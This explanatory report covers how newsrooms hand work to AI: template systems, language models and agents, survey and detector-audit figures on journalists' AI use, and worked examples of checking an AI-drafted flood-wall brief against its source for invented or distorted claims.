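# Automating newsroom work with AI: which tasks are handed over, and what happens to quality, accountability and jobs

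## What does it mean to hand newsroom work to AI?

Newsroom automation is the use of software to do work that reporters, editors and producers would otherwise do by hand. *Automated Journalism* (Yeung and Dodds, 2024) uses the term "automated journalism" for computer programs that help to collect, produce and distribute news, from transcribing recorded interviews to publishing articles with no staff on duty. Most of this is now called AI, which is a loose term. Columbia Journalism Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024), which draws on 134 interviews with news workers in the United States, Britain and Germany, defines AI as the computer simulation of human skills in narrowly defined domains, typically with programs that learn from data. Delegating a newsroom task means handing it to software, in whole or in part, whether or not a person checks the result.

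### One story in four stages

Suppose a river floods a small town overnight. The local paper covers the story in four stages: gathering information, producing the report, editing it and distributing it to readers.

To gather the news, a reporter rings the fire brigade, drives out to the bridge, reads the river gauge and sits through the council's emergency meeting. Software can watch official feeds and social media for signs of trouble, transcribe the meeting, pull the list of closed roads out of a long document and help check whether a photograph is genuine. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of AI tools for every stage of news work, lists working examples of most of these tasks. The news agency Reuters has used a system called Tracer to find newsworthy leads, and the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, runs a "Minutes Project" that transcribes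 and summarises public meetings.

In production, someone turns this material into a report, a headline, a three-line summary for the newspaper's app, a map and perhaps a translation for residents who read another language. A language model can draft all of the texts, but its share of the work varies a good deal by task. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, point out that an AI-written headline is a limited contribution, while an AI-written first draft shifts much more of the authorship to the software.

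In editing, a second person checks names and figures, cuts the text, fits it to the house style and decides when it is ready. Software can correct the style, compare some claims with a database and attach tags, the standard labels for topics, people and places that let other programs sort and find the story. In distribution, the last stage, a person or program chooses the story's place on the home page, sends the phone alert and picks the readers who will see it. Recommendation software makes these choices separately for each reader, and paywall software can also vary how much each reader can see. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, shows visitors different amounts of its journalism depending on how likely they seem to subscribe. A newspaper using such a system during a flood would have to decide whether the software may put the list of closed roads behind the paywall.

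### Three generations of tools

The oldest tools are template systems. A journalist or programmer writes sentences with gaps in them, and the software follows rules to choose a sentence and fills the gaps from a database. For example, if a river gauge reads above the warning mark, the software prints "The river stood at __ metres at __, __ above the warning level"; if not, it prints a less urgent sentence. The method suits any subject that arrives as clean figures. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026), in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design*, give the example of football, where a machine-readable list of goals, minutes and penalties yields a match report that is often worse than a sports journalist's but may still be good enough. The report is limited to what the database contains, so it can state the height of the water but cannot mention that the flood wall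 had been awaiting repair for two years, unless somebody anticipated the need for that sentence. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska (2025), in *Journalistic Agency and Power in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, add that rigid templates also fix the shape of the story.

Machine learning works from examples instead of written rules. Given thousands of archived stories that editors have already tagged, a program learns the patterns that go with each tag and can then label the flood story. The same approach can estimate which readers are likely to open the story, or detect a sudden rise in posts from one district. These programs produce labels, scores or rankings, not written stories. Because they rely on past patterns, they do worst on events unlike any in the examples.

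Large language models, the third generation, are AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text and that produce new text in response to an instruction. One model can summarise the council meeting, draft the report, suggest headlines and translate the result, jobs that used to need separate programs or could not be automated at all. Bastian and colleagues see this as the break with the past, because the unpredictability of news had limited automated writing to highly structured subjects. But publishers have less control over language models than over earlier systems. A publisher can read and change the formula that ranks its home page, but while it can reword its instructions to a language model, it cannot see how the model turns them into text, and the same instruction can produce a different text next time.

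An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out several steps on its own, such as searching, writing and publishing. Florent Daudens, who founded an agent platform for journalists, told Aspen Digital that a good prompt saves a reporter twenty minutes, while a workflow of agents, with the reporter stepping in at the right moments, changes what one person can cover in a week. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Ryan Merket, founder of the American outlet RuntimeWire, spotted a disclosure in the live transcript of a security conference. He fed the transcript to his agents, which compared it with official materials and existing incident records. Merket judged the disclosure newsworthy, and the first version of the story was online about six minutes after he fed in the transcript.

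Agents are much weaker at the part of reporting that depends on other people. *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026) describes several AI agents that applied for an advertised freelance writing job. They wrote better than one might expect, but the ones that tried to report could not get sources to talk to them. In the flooded town, an agent could publish the gauge readings and the council's statement within minutes but still have no account from the family on the roof.

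### From earnings reports to chatbots

CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* dates the beginnings of automation in journalism to more than 50 years ago. The AP had long used software for much of its sports "agate", the columns of results in small type, before it automated written stories. In June 2014, as Poynter (2014) reported, it announced that a template system from Automated Insights would write company earnings stories, producing up to 4,400 a quarter instead of the 300 its staff had managed. By January 2015 output had reached 3,000 a quarter. Other publishers automated finance, weather and sports reports in the same way, and this changed little for some years. Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and anyone in a newsroom could ask for a news story in plain words. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska cite the technology site CNET and the magazine *Men's Journal* as early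 cases in which generative AI drafted substantial articles with little or no human oversight, a practice that researchers have linked to stories full of factual errors. Kahn reports that by December 2026 the database Jindex.ai had recorded about 30 outlets worldwide that have built their whole workflow around AI.

### The scale of delegation

A newsroom that "uses AI to write" may still have people do much of the work or very little of it. Most practice falls at one of four points on this scale. The table applies them to one task in the flood story, the short morning update on water levels, closed roads and emergency shelters.

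| Point on the scale | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests | Lists newly closed roads and proposes headlines | Writes the update and takes or ignores the suggestions |
| AI drafts, a person rewrites | Turns the fire brigade's statement and the gauge data into a rough text | Makes further calls, rewrites the text and keeps what holds up |
| AI drafts, a person approves | Produces a finished update in house style | Reads it, then publishes it or sends it back |
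| AI publishes alone | Writes and posts a new version every hour | Sets the rules beforehand and sees the text when readers do, if at all |

Engineers have used graded scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines; the levels of automated driving are a later example. *Transparency in Language Generation* (2020) applied the idea to writing, with six levels ranging from wholly human text to text that no person supervises. For agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts systems by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In that scheme, the agent turns to an approver only when it fails, meets a risky step or needs a permission, whereas a newsroom editor who approves AI drafts is supposed to read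 every one.

The same tool can be used with different degrees of human control. The American platform Daily News generates local stories, largely from transcripts of public meetings, for 45 digital papers. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, 34 of these have a human editor, who can make as many or as few decisions as they like, and 11 carry a notice that they are automated editions without a local editor. Readers in neighbouring towns could therefore get flood reports from the same software, one that an editor had rewritten and one that nobody had seen before publication.

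A task can also move along the scale over time. When the AP's first automated earnings stories appeared in July 2014, people checked all of them. Full automation was the aim from the start, but the agency's managing editor, Lou Ferrara, told Beaujon (2014) that "the tap isn't fully open yet". Testing turned up a fair number of errors, and the AP and its partners fixed the causes. By early 2015 almost the only remaining mistakes came from wrong figures in the source data, the AP's Philana Patterson told White in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. She put the error rate well below that of the old handwritten reports. This is the AP's account of its own project, but relying on past tests makes sense for templates, because they keep applying the rules that were tested. It makes less sense for language models, which compose each text afresh, so a hundred clean updates are weaker evidence that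 the next one will be clean.

### Why a language model makes things up

A fabrication is a statement, quotation or source that the AI invented. Computer scientists usually call this a "hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. Kalai and colleagues compare generating true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that a model's error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting, as long as there are far more possible wrong answers than right ones. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as in spelling, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. If a fifth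 of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the expected error rate on birthdays at this stage is at least a fifth, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but most of the tests they use to measure progress reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns the point about once in 365 tries and "I don't know" never does, so a model tuned to these tests learns to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model of May 2025 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They propose changing the scoring of the main tests so that an honest "I don't know" is no longer penalised.

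News is full of facts that, like a birthday, can't be worked out from other facts, such as the age of a rescued man or the name of the school serving as a shelter. This morning's facts aren't in a model's training text, so a reporter has to supply them. That helps, but it doesn't rule out errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier studies in which systems added plausible content that wasn't in the source when they summarised documents, translated text or put database records into words.

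Such errors are hard to see because they are specific and well written. A model that lacks the date tends to write "30 September" rather than "some time in autumn". Sorrentino and colleagues describe how language models reproduce the vocabulary of news ("according to sources"), its ordering of facts by importance and even the style of a particular paper. Copy in good house style has normally been edited already, so a journalist can reasonably relax on seeing it, but AI text can have that style without having been edited. The review also describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which deadlines make worse. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work, so it explains why editors might miss fabrications better than it shows how often they do. It is most relevant to the third point of the scale, where a person approves a finished text.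 *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of that role.

### Quality, accountability and labour

Delegating newsroom work to AI can reduce quality even when every sentence is true, because software finds what is already online. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Koliska warn that coverage built only on digital sources may overemphasise topics already under discussion and miss those that nobody has raised. In the flooded town, such coverage might miss the street whose residents do not post online.

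Automation can make it harder to tell who is accountable for a mistake. If an update sends drivers towards a closed bridge, the fault may lie with the reporter who wrote the instruction, the editor who approved the text, the publisher who set up the system or the company that built the model. Merket puts his own name on every RuntimeWire story for this reason. Many newsroom policies rely on human oversight instead, but the Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* argues that this can create an illusion of control, because oversight does not increase as systems become more complex.

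The third risk is to journalists' jobs and the content of their work. The AP estimated that automated earnings stories freed about 20 per cent of the time its staff had spent on them, and Poynter (2015) reported that no jobs had been lost as a result. But language models can do part of almost any job, unlike template systems, which did one narrow task. Columbia Journalism Review's 2024 study concluded that the technology was mature enough to replace at least some journalists, and that any time saved was as likely to be taken up by new demands as to be spent on better journalism. Unions at the *New York Times*, ProPublica and McClatchy have since raised formal concerns about AI with their employers.

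## Which tasks do journalists hand over, and how often?

Journalists mostly use AI to rework existing material, for example to transcribe interviews, translate foreign documents into English or correct the grammar in a draft. Far fewer use it to write first drafts. Most surveys agree on this, but their headline figures for AI use range from 56 to 96 per cent, largely because the researchers surveyed different groups and asked different questions.

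### A random sample of British journalists

The best-designed survey is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, published in November 2025. Neil Thurman and Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri of LMU Munich ran the fieldwork between 29 August and 4 November 2024. They took 40,040 names from Roxhill, a database of journalists and media outlets, picked 18,263 at random and emailed each of them up to ten times. Only people who were invited could take part. They then looked up the people who had answered and kept the 1,004 who earned at least half their income from journalism or spent at least 18 hours a week on it.

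Because the survey invited journalists at random, AI enthusiasts could not simply volunteer, although they may have been more likely to reply. The response rate was at least 5.5 per cent, and probably higher because many emails bounced. Compared with the 2021 census, the sample overrepresented men by about 7 percentage points and people over 39 by about 17. Men reported somewhat more AI use than women, and older journalists somewhat less than younger ones, so the two biases partly offset each other. The margin of error is 3 percentage points for questions that everyone answered and up to 6 for some others.

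Respondents said how often they worked with AI on each of 31 journalistic tasks. Twenty-seven per cent used it for at least one task every day and another 29 per cent at least once a week, which gives the headline figure of 56 per cent. A further 16 per cent used it one to three times a month, 11 per cent less often and 16 per cent never. The definition of AI covered everything from rule-based automation to machine learning, so template systems counted as well as chatbots.

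Transcription and captioning were the most common uses, with 49 per cent of journalists using AI for them at least monthly, followed by translation (33 per cent) and grammar checking or copy-editing (30 per cent). The share was 22 per cent for story research, 16 per cent for brainstorming, 16 per cent for headlines and other parts of articles, 12 per cent for checking facts or sources, and 10 per cent for first drafts. Few used AI to generate still images (6 per cent), audio (4 per cent) or video (2 per cent).

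The order changes if only daily use counts. Grammar checking leads with 14 per cent, ahead of transcription with 8 and translation with 5, probably because many journalists write every day but record interviews less often. Headlines and story research follow at 4 per cent each, so a small group already used AI daily for work that involves editorial judgement. The Reuters Institute suggests that language processing tops the list because journalists worry less about mistakes there than in fact-checking or breaking news. Reporters can also check a doubtful line in a transcript against the recording.

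How often journalists used AI varied by beat, age and seniority. Among business reporters, 43 per cent used it at least weekly, compared with 21 per cent of lifestyle reporters. The share was 42 per cent among journalists under 30 and 29 per cent among those aged 50 and over. Among the most senior managers, 18 per cent used AI every day, three times the share among journalists with limited editorial responsibility. Freelancers used it about as often as permanent staff after accounting for age and gender, since anyone can now use a chatbot without an employer's software budget.

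Among respondents, 62 per cent saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 15 per cent saw it as a large or very large opportunity. Five per cent saw both, and 29 per cent saw neither. Even among the most senior group, who often drive the introduction of AI, 53 per cent saw a large threat and 34 per cent a large opportunity. Daily users were almost evenly split, with 48 per cent seeing a large threat and 45 per cent a large opportunity. The Reuters Institute takes this as a sign that using AI shapes attitudes to it, but a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that journalists who already liked AI were more likely to take it up.

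This is also one of the oldest surveys considered here. The researchers finished collecting answers two years ago, and respondents overwhelmingly expected their outlets to use more AI. The ranking of tasks may have changed less than the percentages.

### Switzerland, Germany and the PR industry

The University of Zurich's *Clear Majority of Swiss Media Professionals Use AI Tools* (2025) reports on an online survey of 730 media professionals in Switzerland's three main language regions. Of these, 87 per cent use AI tools in their work, including 18 per cent who do so only rarely and 17 per cent who rely on them heavily. Silke Fürst, who led the study, said that journalists mainly use the tools for support, such as transcribing, improving texts and finding ideas for titles, and rarely use them to produce whole texts, images or videos in their daily work. A digitalisation programme of Zurich's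 universities funded the study, and a media workers' union and several journalists' associations supported it.

In the Zurich survey, about 18 per cent of respondents said they lacked the time to check AI-generated information carefully, and 24 per cent said they lacked the time to add information from their own sources. Most said that their newsroom had no systematic quality checks for AI use or that they didn't know of any.

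The German publishers' association BDZV produces a yearly survey with Retresco, a company that sells AI software to publishers. According to their *KI-Reifegrad-Report 2025* (2025), 96 per cent of German media houses use AI in the newsroom. The main finding of the *KI-Reifegrad-Report 2026* (2026), published in October, was that media houses saw gains in efficiency, but savings, reader loyalty and revenue had fallen short of their expectations.

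Individual journalists gave a lower figure. The Hamburg press release distributor news aktuell surveyed 1,011 journalists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland online from 6 May to 10 June 2025, according to its *Medien-Trendmonitor 2025* (2025). The AI instalment of the Swiss edition, news aktuell's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* (2025), covers 775 respondents, 70 per cent of whom worked with AI tools. Of these users, 76 per cent used AI for translation, 70 per cent for transcription and 66 per cent for research and data analysis. Hardly any used it to produce audio or manage reader comments.

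Two smaller German polls are more recent. The broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and three universities questioned 204 members of the broadcaster's AI for Media Network between 13 February and 24 March 2026. idw's *Befragung zu KI in Medienhäusern* (2026) lists the main uses as translation, transcription, research, finding topics, and writing and editing texts. In October 2026 the investigative newsroom Correctiv and the trade magazine *journalist* published the *Umfrage von Correctiv und journalist* (2026), a poll of just under 130 media workers. About 80 per cent said they used AI regularly. Even with a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points.

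The largest of these surveys, *State of the Media 2026*, covered 1,899 journalists and was run by Cision, an American company that sells software to PR departments. According to Press Gazette, 48 per cent used AI to brainstorm angles and interview questions, 43 per cent for research and fact-checking, and 41 per cent to transcribe or summarise interviews and audio. This order differs from that in the British results.

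The table sets the three sets of task figures side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Task | UK, 2024: all journalists, at least monthly (Reuters Institute) | 2025: AI users only (news aktuell) | 2026: Cision's survey (Press Gazette) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 49% (with captioning) | 70% | 41% (with summarising) |
| Translation | 33% | 76% | – |
| Grammar checking, copy-editing | 30% | – | – |
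| Story research | 22% | 66% (with data analysis) | 43% (with fact-checking) |
| Brainstorming | 16% | – | 48% |
| Headlines and other parts of articles | 16% | – | – |
| Checking facts and sources | 12% | – | See story research |
| First drafts | 10% | – | – |
| Generating still images | 6% | – | – |
| Generating video | 2% | – | – |

### Why the figures differ

The figures in the table differ partly because they are percentages of different groups. Those from news aktuell cover only the 538 respondents who use AI. As a share of all 775 respondents, transcription drops from 70 to 49 per cent, the same as the British figure, and translation from 76 to 53 per cent. Translation still ranks higher than in Britain, which is plausible for Swiss and other German-speaking journalists who work with several languages.

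The wording of the question can matter even more. The British researchers first asked 1,004 journalists in general terms how often they worked with AI, and 36 per cent said "never" while 34 per cent said at least weekly. When the same people then saw a list of 31 tasks, the figures were 16 and 56 per cent. The Reuters Institute attributes the difference to memory, since a journalist who thinks of AI as a chatbot may remember the transcription software only on seeing "transcription" on a list. The adoption rate for the same sample can therefore be 11 per cent (daily use, general question) or 84 per cent (any use, with the list). The Swiss figure of 87 per cent is close to the second of these because it also includes people who rarely use the tools.

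Self-selection raises the figures further. Bayerischer Rundfunk surveyed members of its network on AI in the media, and more than 80 per cent of them described their employer's attitude to AI as favourable, while 39 per cent of the British sample described their outlet as supportive. Some of that gap may reflect the country or the roughly 15 months between the surveys, but people who join an AI network are also more likely to work for employers who welcome AI. The small Correctiv poll could have a similar problem, since keen users and worried opponents both have more reason to answer a questionnaire about AI than colleagues who rarely think about it.

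A figure for media houses can't be compared directly with one for journalists. A regional publisher counts towards the 96 per cent if a single team uses AI to write headlines, even if its court reporter has never used it. The headline in news aktuell's report blurs this distinction by stating that 70 per cent of newsrooms use AI, although the question was whether the respondent personally works with it.

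Managers are also likely to report more AI than their staff do. BDZV and Retresco aimed the questionnaire for their *KI-Reifegrad-Report 2026* (2026) at executives and heads of AI, who are best placed to know about a new system and most likely to have ordered it. Staff often know less, and fewer than half of employees know their company's AI strategy, according to the two organisations' press release *BDZV & Retresco präsentieren KI-Reifegrad-Report 2025* (2025). In Britain a fifth of respondents couldn't say how far their newsroom had integrated AI. Of those who could, 40 per cent said not at all and most of the rest called it limited. Only 4 per cent described it as extensive or full. Managers and reporters can truthfully give different answers, for example when a manager has bought a licence for the whole newsroom and a reporter has never logged in.

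The sellers also have an interest in the results. Retresco profits if publishers believe that all their competitors use AI, while Cision and news aktuell want to know how journalists work so that their clients can reach them. This doesn't show that their figures are wrong, but they deserve less weight than figures from a random sample.

### Measuring AI in published articles

Researchers can also look for AI use in published articles instead of asking journalists about it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran every article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a text came from a language model. Pangram labels each text human-written, AI-generated or mixed, where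 mixed means that some passages look human and others look like AI.

The detector, Pangram, classed 5.2 per cent of the 186,507 articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as mixed, 9.1 per cent in all. These percentages depend on how often it wrongly flags human writing. Pangram's makers put that rate at about 0.001 per cent for news, and two of them, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, co-wrote the paper. Russell and colleagues also cite a separate test by Jabarian and Imas that found a rate of 0.08 per cent. At that higher rate, about 150 of the 17,059 articles Pangram flagged would have been flagged wrongly.

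Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have written with ChatGPT. Pangram flagged 5 of them, or 0.1 per cent. They also ran 1,000 news articles through a rival detector, GPTZero, which agreed with Pangram on 98.4 per cent of the articles Pangram had called human but only 78.4 per cent of those it had called AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the two programs treat mixed texts differently. If roughly a fifth of the flagged articles were discounted, the share would be nearer 7 per cent than 9, still far above what false alarms alone would produce.

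A low false-alarm rate doesn't show how much AI text the detector misses. It may miss an AI draft that a journalist has thoroughly rewritten, and it can't detect AI used for research or for transcribing interviews. Machine translation can also hide AI writing. When the researchers machine-translated 300 English articles into 12 languages, the AI scores fell by 13 per cent on average.

AI use varied widely between papers and subjects. Pangram flagged 1.7 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000, against 9.3 per cent at smaller ones. The chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media were both above 15 per cent, while Hearst and Nash Holdings were below 1 per cent. Weather stories had the highest average AI score of any subject (27.7 per cent), followed by science and technology (16.1 per cent) and health (11.7 per cent). Stories about war and crime scored lowest, at around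 5 per cent. At Advance Publications, 81 per cent of weather reports showed AI use.

Pangram flagged 31 per cent of articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, against 8 per cent of those in English. Translation probably doesn't explain the gap, because it tended to lower the scores in the researchers' test, though they tested only one translation model and call these results exploratory. The sample leans towards local papers and includes only sites with a working news feed, so the overall figure of 9 per cent is not an estimate for American journalism as a whole.

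Russell and colleagues separately examined 44,803 opinion articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The share flagged for AI text rose from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025. Between June and September 2025, it was 4.6 per cent for opinion pieces and 0.7 per cent for news in these papers. Most of the flagged writers were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. The share for regular columnists stayed below 0.5 per cent. Much of the AI text at these papers therefore came from outside the newsroom, and a survey of staff journalists would miss it.

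Sources can also introduce AI text into articles. In a *Calexico Chronicle* article that Pangram classed as human-written, the researchers found an AI-generated quotation that had probably been supplied to the reporter. In Cision's survey, 53 per cent of journalists opposed AI-generated pitches and press releases, but a reporter who pastes in an emailed statement may not know whether its author used AI.

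### Admitted and actual use

Journalists answering a confidential questionnaire seem to report at least as much AI writing as a detector can find in print. Of the 34,608 writers in the audit's American sample, 1,453, or about 4 per cent, produced at least some AI text. In the British survey, 10 per cent said they used AI for first drafts at least monthly, and 16 per cent for parts of articles. The comparison is rough because the data come from different countries and the audit covers only three months, in which some writers published very little. But the figures don't support reading the audit as proof that journalists hide their AI use from researchers. Much of the under-reporting in surveys looks like forgetting, as the two versions of the British question suggest.

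Journalists may be less open with colleagues and employers about using AI. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks for which British journalists used AI themselves, but only eighth among those for which they had seen their outlet use it. The Reuters Institute suggests embarrassment as one possible explanation. Digiday reported that 42.3 per cent of journalists surveyed by the transcription company Trint used generative AI tools that their employer had not licensed. Only 17 per cent saw such "shadow AI" as a challenge for newsrooms. This use isn't necessarily secret, since editors may know about it and not mind. But a publisher that counts only its own licences will underestimate its staff's AI use and can't tell which companies receive their notes and transcripts.

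Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found a disclosure of AI use in 7 of them, or 3.5 per cent. Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 2 and 7 per cent. A missing notice is not always a breach, because 43 per cent of all flagged articles were mixed, and in some of those the AI may only have polished a few sentences. Readers also usually had no published standard to apply. The researchers found public AI policies at only 14 of the 200 newspapers, of which 12 allowed AI and 2 banned it.

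## How does AI write, shorten and translate news?

People check template systems that write news by testing and correcting their rules, but they have to compare each draft from a language model with its source.

### A template for company earnings

The Associated Press's automated earnings stories use a feed of company figures from Zacks Investment Research. Poynter reported that the stories also describe the business and include the company's own forecasts. In *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford wrote that the AP aimed to free journalists for beat reporting and building up sources. Managing editor Lou Ferrara told Beaujon he wanted to get out of "the data processing business".

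A simple version of such a system needs two numbers, this quarter's profit and the profit for the same quarter a year earlier. The software works out the percentage change:

p = (new − old) / old × 100

The software then fills in the sentence "Profit rose p per cent to Y", where p is the percentage change and Y is the new profit. If profit goes from $4 million to $5 million, it prints "Profit rose 25 per cent to $5 million". When p is negative, another rule changes "rose" to "fell" and drops the minus sign.

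These rules fail when a company moves from a loss of $2 million to a profit of $3 million. The formula divides the $5 million change by −$2 million, so p is −250 and the software prints "Profit fell 250 per cent to $3 million". When a loss grows from $2 million to $3 million, p is +50 and the story wrongly reports that profit rose.

Ignoring the minus sign in the old figure would give +250 per cent. The direction is right, but the figure has no useful meaning because a profit can't be a percentage increase on a loss. It is better to check the signs first and choose the sentence accordingly.

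| A year ago | Now | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | Profit rose (or fell) p per cent to Y |
| Loss | Profit | The company made a profit of Y, after a loss of X a year earlier |
| Profit | Loss | The company made a loss of Y, after a profit of X a year earlier |
| Loss | Loss | The company's loss widened (or narrowed) to Y from X |

Even this table is incomplete. If the old profit is zero, the formula divides by zero, and if it is $10,000, a new profit of $3 million gives a rise of 29,900 per cent. Programmers find such cases by anticipating them or by seeing a wrong sentence during testing.

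Rules for choosing sentences cannot correct a wrong figure in the data feed. If the previous figure was 4 million and somebody types 50 million instead of 5 million, the software reports a rise of 1,150 per cent. Another rule could hold back any story reporting such a large change until a person has checked it, but it would also delay stories about real jumps, which are often the most newsworthy.

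### Drafting with a language model

A language model doesn't need a rule for every case. Given a loss in one period and a profit in the next, it will normally write that the company has returned to profit. But nobody can list in advance every sentence it might produce, so people check its drafts instead of writing rules.

The journalist gives the model an instruction, for example "Write a news brief of 120 words, use only the text below and copy quotations exactly", and pastes in the source text. The newsroom's tool can add house-style rules, such as how to write dates and job titles. The journalist then checks each claim in the model's draft against the source.

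Suppose the council of Aldbrook, an invented town, sends out this press release after a flood:

> Aldbrook Town Council voted on Monday to spend €2.4 million on repairing the flood wall along the River Arn. Work is due to start in March and should take about nine months. The flood of 14 October damaged 600 metres of the wall and let water into 85 homes. The regional government will cover up to 60 per cent of the cost, and the council will borrow the rest. "This gives residents some certainty before next winter," said the mayor, Helen Ward. The council has not yet chosen a contractor. Residents can see the plans at the town hall from 12 January.

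A model might turn it into this brief of 120 words:

> Aldbrook town council decided on Monday to spend €2.4 million repairing the town's flood wall. Work will start in March and finish by December. The flood of 14 October, the worst in the town for decades, damaged 600 metres of the wall along the River Arn and drove 85 families from their homes. The regional government will cover 60 per cent of the cost, and the council will borrow the rest. "This gives residents certainty before next winter," said the mayor, Helen Ward. The town hall will display the plans from 12 January. The council expects to choose a contractor before work begins.

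| Claim in the brief | Does the press release support it? |
|---|---|
| The council decided on Monday to spend €2.4 million | Yes |
| Work will start in March and finish by December | Partly: the dates are only a plan |
| The flood was the worst for decades | No |
| It damaged 600 metres of the wall | Yes |
| It drove 85 families from their homes | No: water entered 85 homes |
| The region will cover 60 per cent | Partly: up to 60 per cent |
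| The council will borrow the rest | Yes |
| The mayor's quotation | No: the word "some" is missing |
| The plans will be at the town hall from 12 January | Yes |
| Residents can see them during normal opening hours | No |
| The council has not yet chosen a contractor | Yes |
| It expects to choose one before work begins | No |

The example has several kinds of error in one short text, but each is easy to miss on a quick read. The line about opening hours is probably even true. The most serious error is the omission of "some" from the quotation, which makes the mayor's promise firmer than the one she gave.

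This check only shows whether the brief matches the press release. The journalist also has to reread the press release for anything important the brief leaves out, and ask someone other than the council whether the figure of 85 homes is right.

Software can speed up the comparison. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a system that turns data into illustrated articles. A separate agent in the system links most numbers, quotations and images to their origin, such as a data source, web address or line of code, so an editor can go straight to it. But a link doesn't prove that the sentence is right, since "60 per cent" in the Aldbrook brief would link to the correct line of the press release.

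A polished draft may still contain factual errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025) used a collection of more than 6,000 news articles to test how well AI agents could find background and write an article from incomplete first-hand material. Similarity to the human-written articles was not a reliable sign of quality.

Some newsrooms use AI to draft stories from other outlets' reporting. *The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) draws on interviews with nine managers and journalists at four Norwegian news organisations, conducted before and after the September 2025 parliamentary election. At the tabloid *Dagbladet*, a reporter can enter a *Daily Mail* story, get a draft in seconds, then correct and post it. *Dagbladet*'s AI manager said that some people wrote three such stories in an evening alongside more important work, and that these stories were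 often the most read of the day. Checking the draft against the *Daily Mail* story will not reveal errors in the original.

### Summaries, headlines and new formats

Editors at the *New York Times* kept asking for quicker ways to draft search headlines, social media posts and one-sentence newsletter summaries of the paper's articles. The paper built one AI tool, Echo, to handle these requests instead of dozens of separate ones, according to IRE's *Inside the New York Times's A.I. Toolkit* (2025). Editors rework the drafts before publication. In the Netherlands, AI summaries and quick recaps seem to have become standard practice, especially on complex, fast-moving subjects such as the war in Ukraine, according to interviews in *On Controlled Change* (2025).

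A summary has little room for qualifications, so "up to 60 per cent" easily becomes "60 per cent". It can also go out of date. If a reporter corrects the number of flooded homes in the article and nobody regenerates the summary, the old number stays at the top of the page.

A headline usually makes one claim, which an editor can check in seconds and correct, for example by changing "Region to pay for flood wall" to the longer but accurate "Region to pay up to 60 per cent of flood wall repair". A subtler problem is that suggested headlines steer the editor towards the model's angle. An editor choosing from five headlines about the money may not notice that the council has no contractor three months before work starts.

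Newsrooms also use AI to turn one format into another. In the Norwegian study, the public broadcaster NRK used it to condense its guide to the political parties, and the tabloid *VG* used it to simplify the language of its election quiz for younger readers. Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's *Plain Dealer*, turns its reporters' podcasts into articles. Its editor says these articles brought in more than 10 million page views in 2025. Tone and context can show listeners that a reporter is guessing or joking, but a written version may present the guess as fact.

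Rewriting can also introduce slanted words. At the Norwegian broadcaster TV2, a student intern used AI tools to help write a quiz that matches voters with parties. One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern hadn't noticed, but an economics journalist who read the quiz before publication did. Checking each claim in the question against the party programmes might well not have revealed the problem, because the problem was the wording.

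### Translation

Machine translation helps journalists read foreign sources and publishers reach new readers. *It's like talking about how I use a pencil* (Nurminen and Havumetsä, 2026) reports on a survey and ten interviews with Finnish journalists. Of the 68 survey respondents, 62 used machine translation at work, mostly with languages they partly knew. Seventy-two per cent would write a news item from machine-translated information only if they knew the original language well or fairly well, and another 18 per cent would not use such information to write one.

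The rule is sensible, because someone who reads some of the language can spot a doubtful sentence, but journalists did not always follow it. For languages other than Swedish and English, more respondents used machine translation than could read the language, and some interviewees trusted it to translate Italian if they knew French or Spanish. The sample is small, and nearly all the answers date from spring 2024. At that time, 98 per cent of users relied on conventional tools such as Google Translate and DeepL, and 10 per cent on language models.

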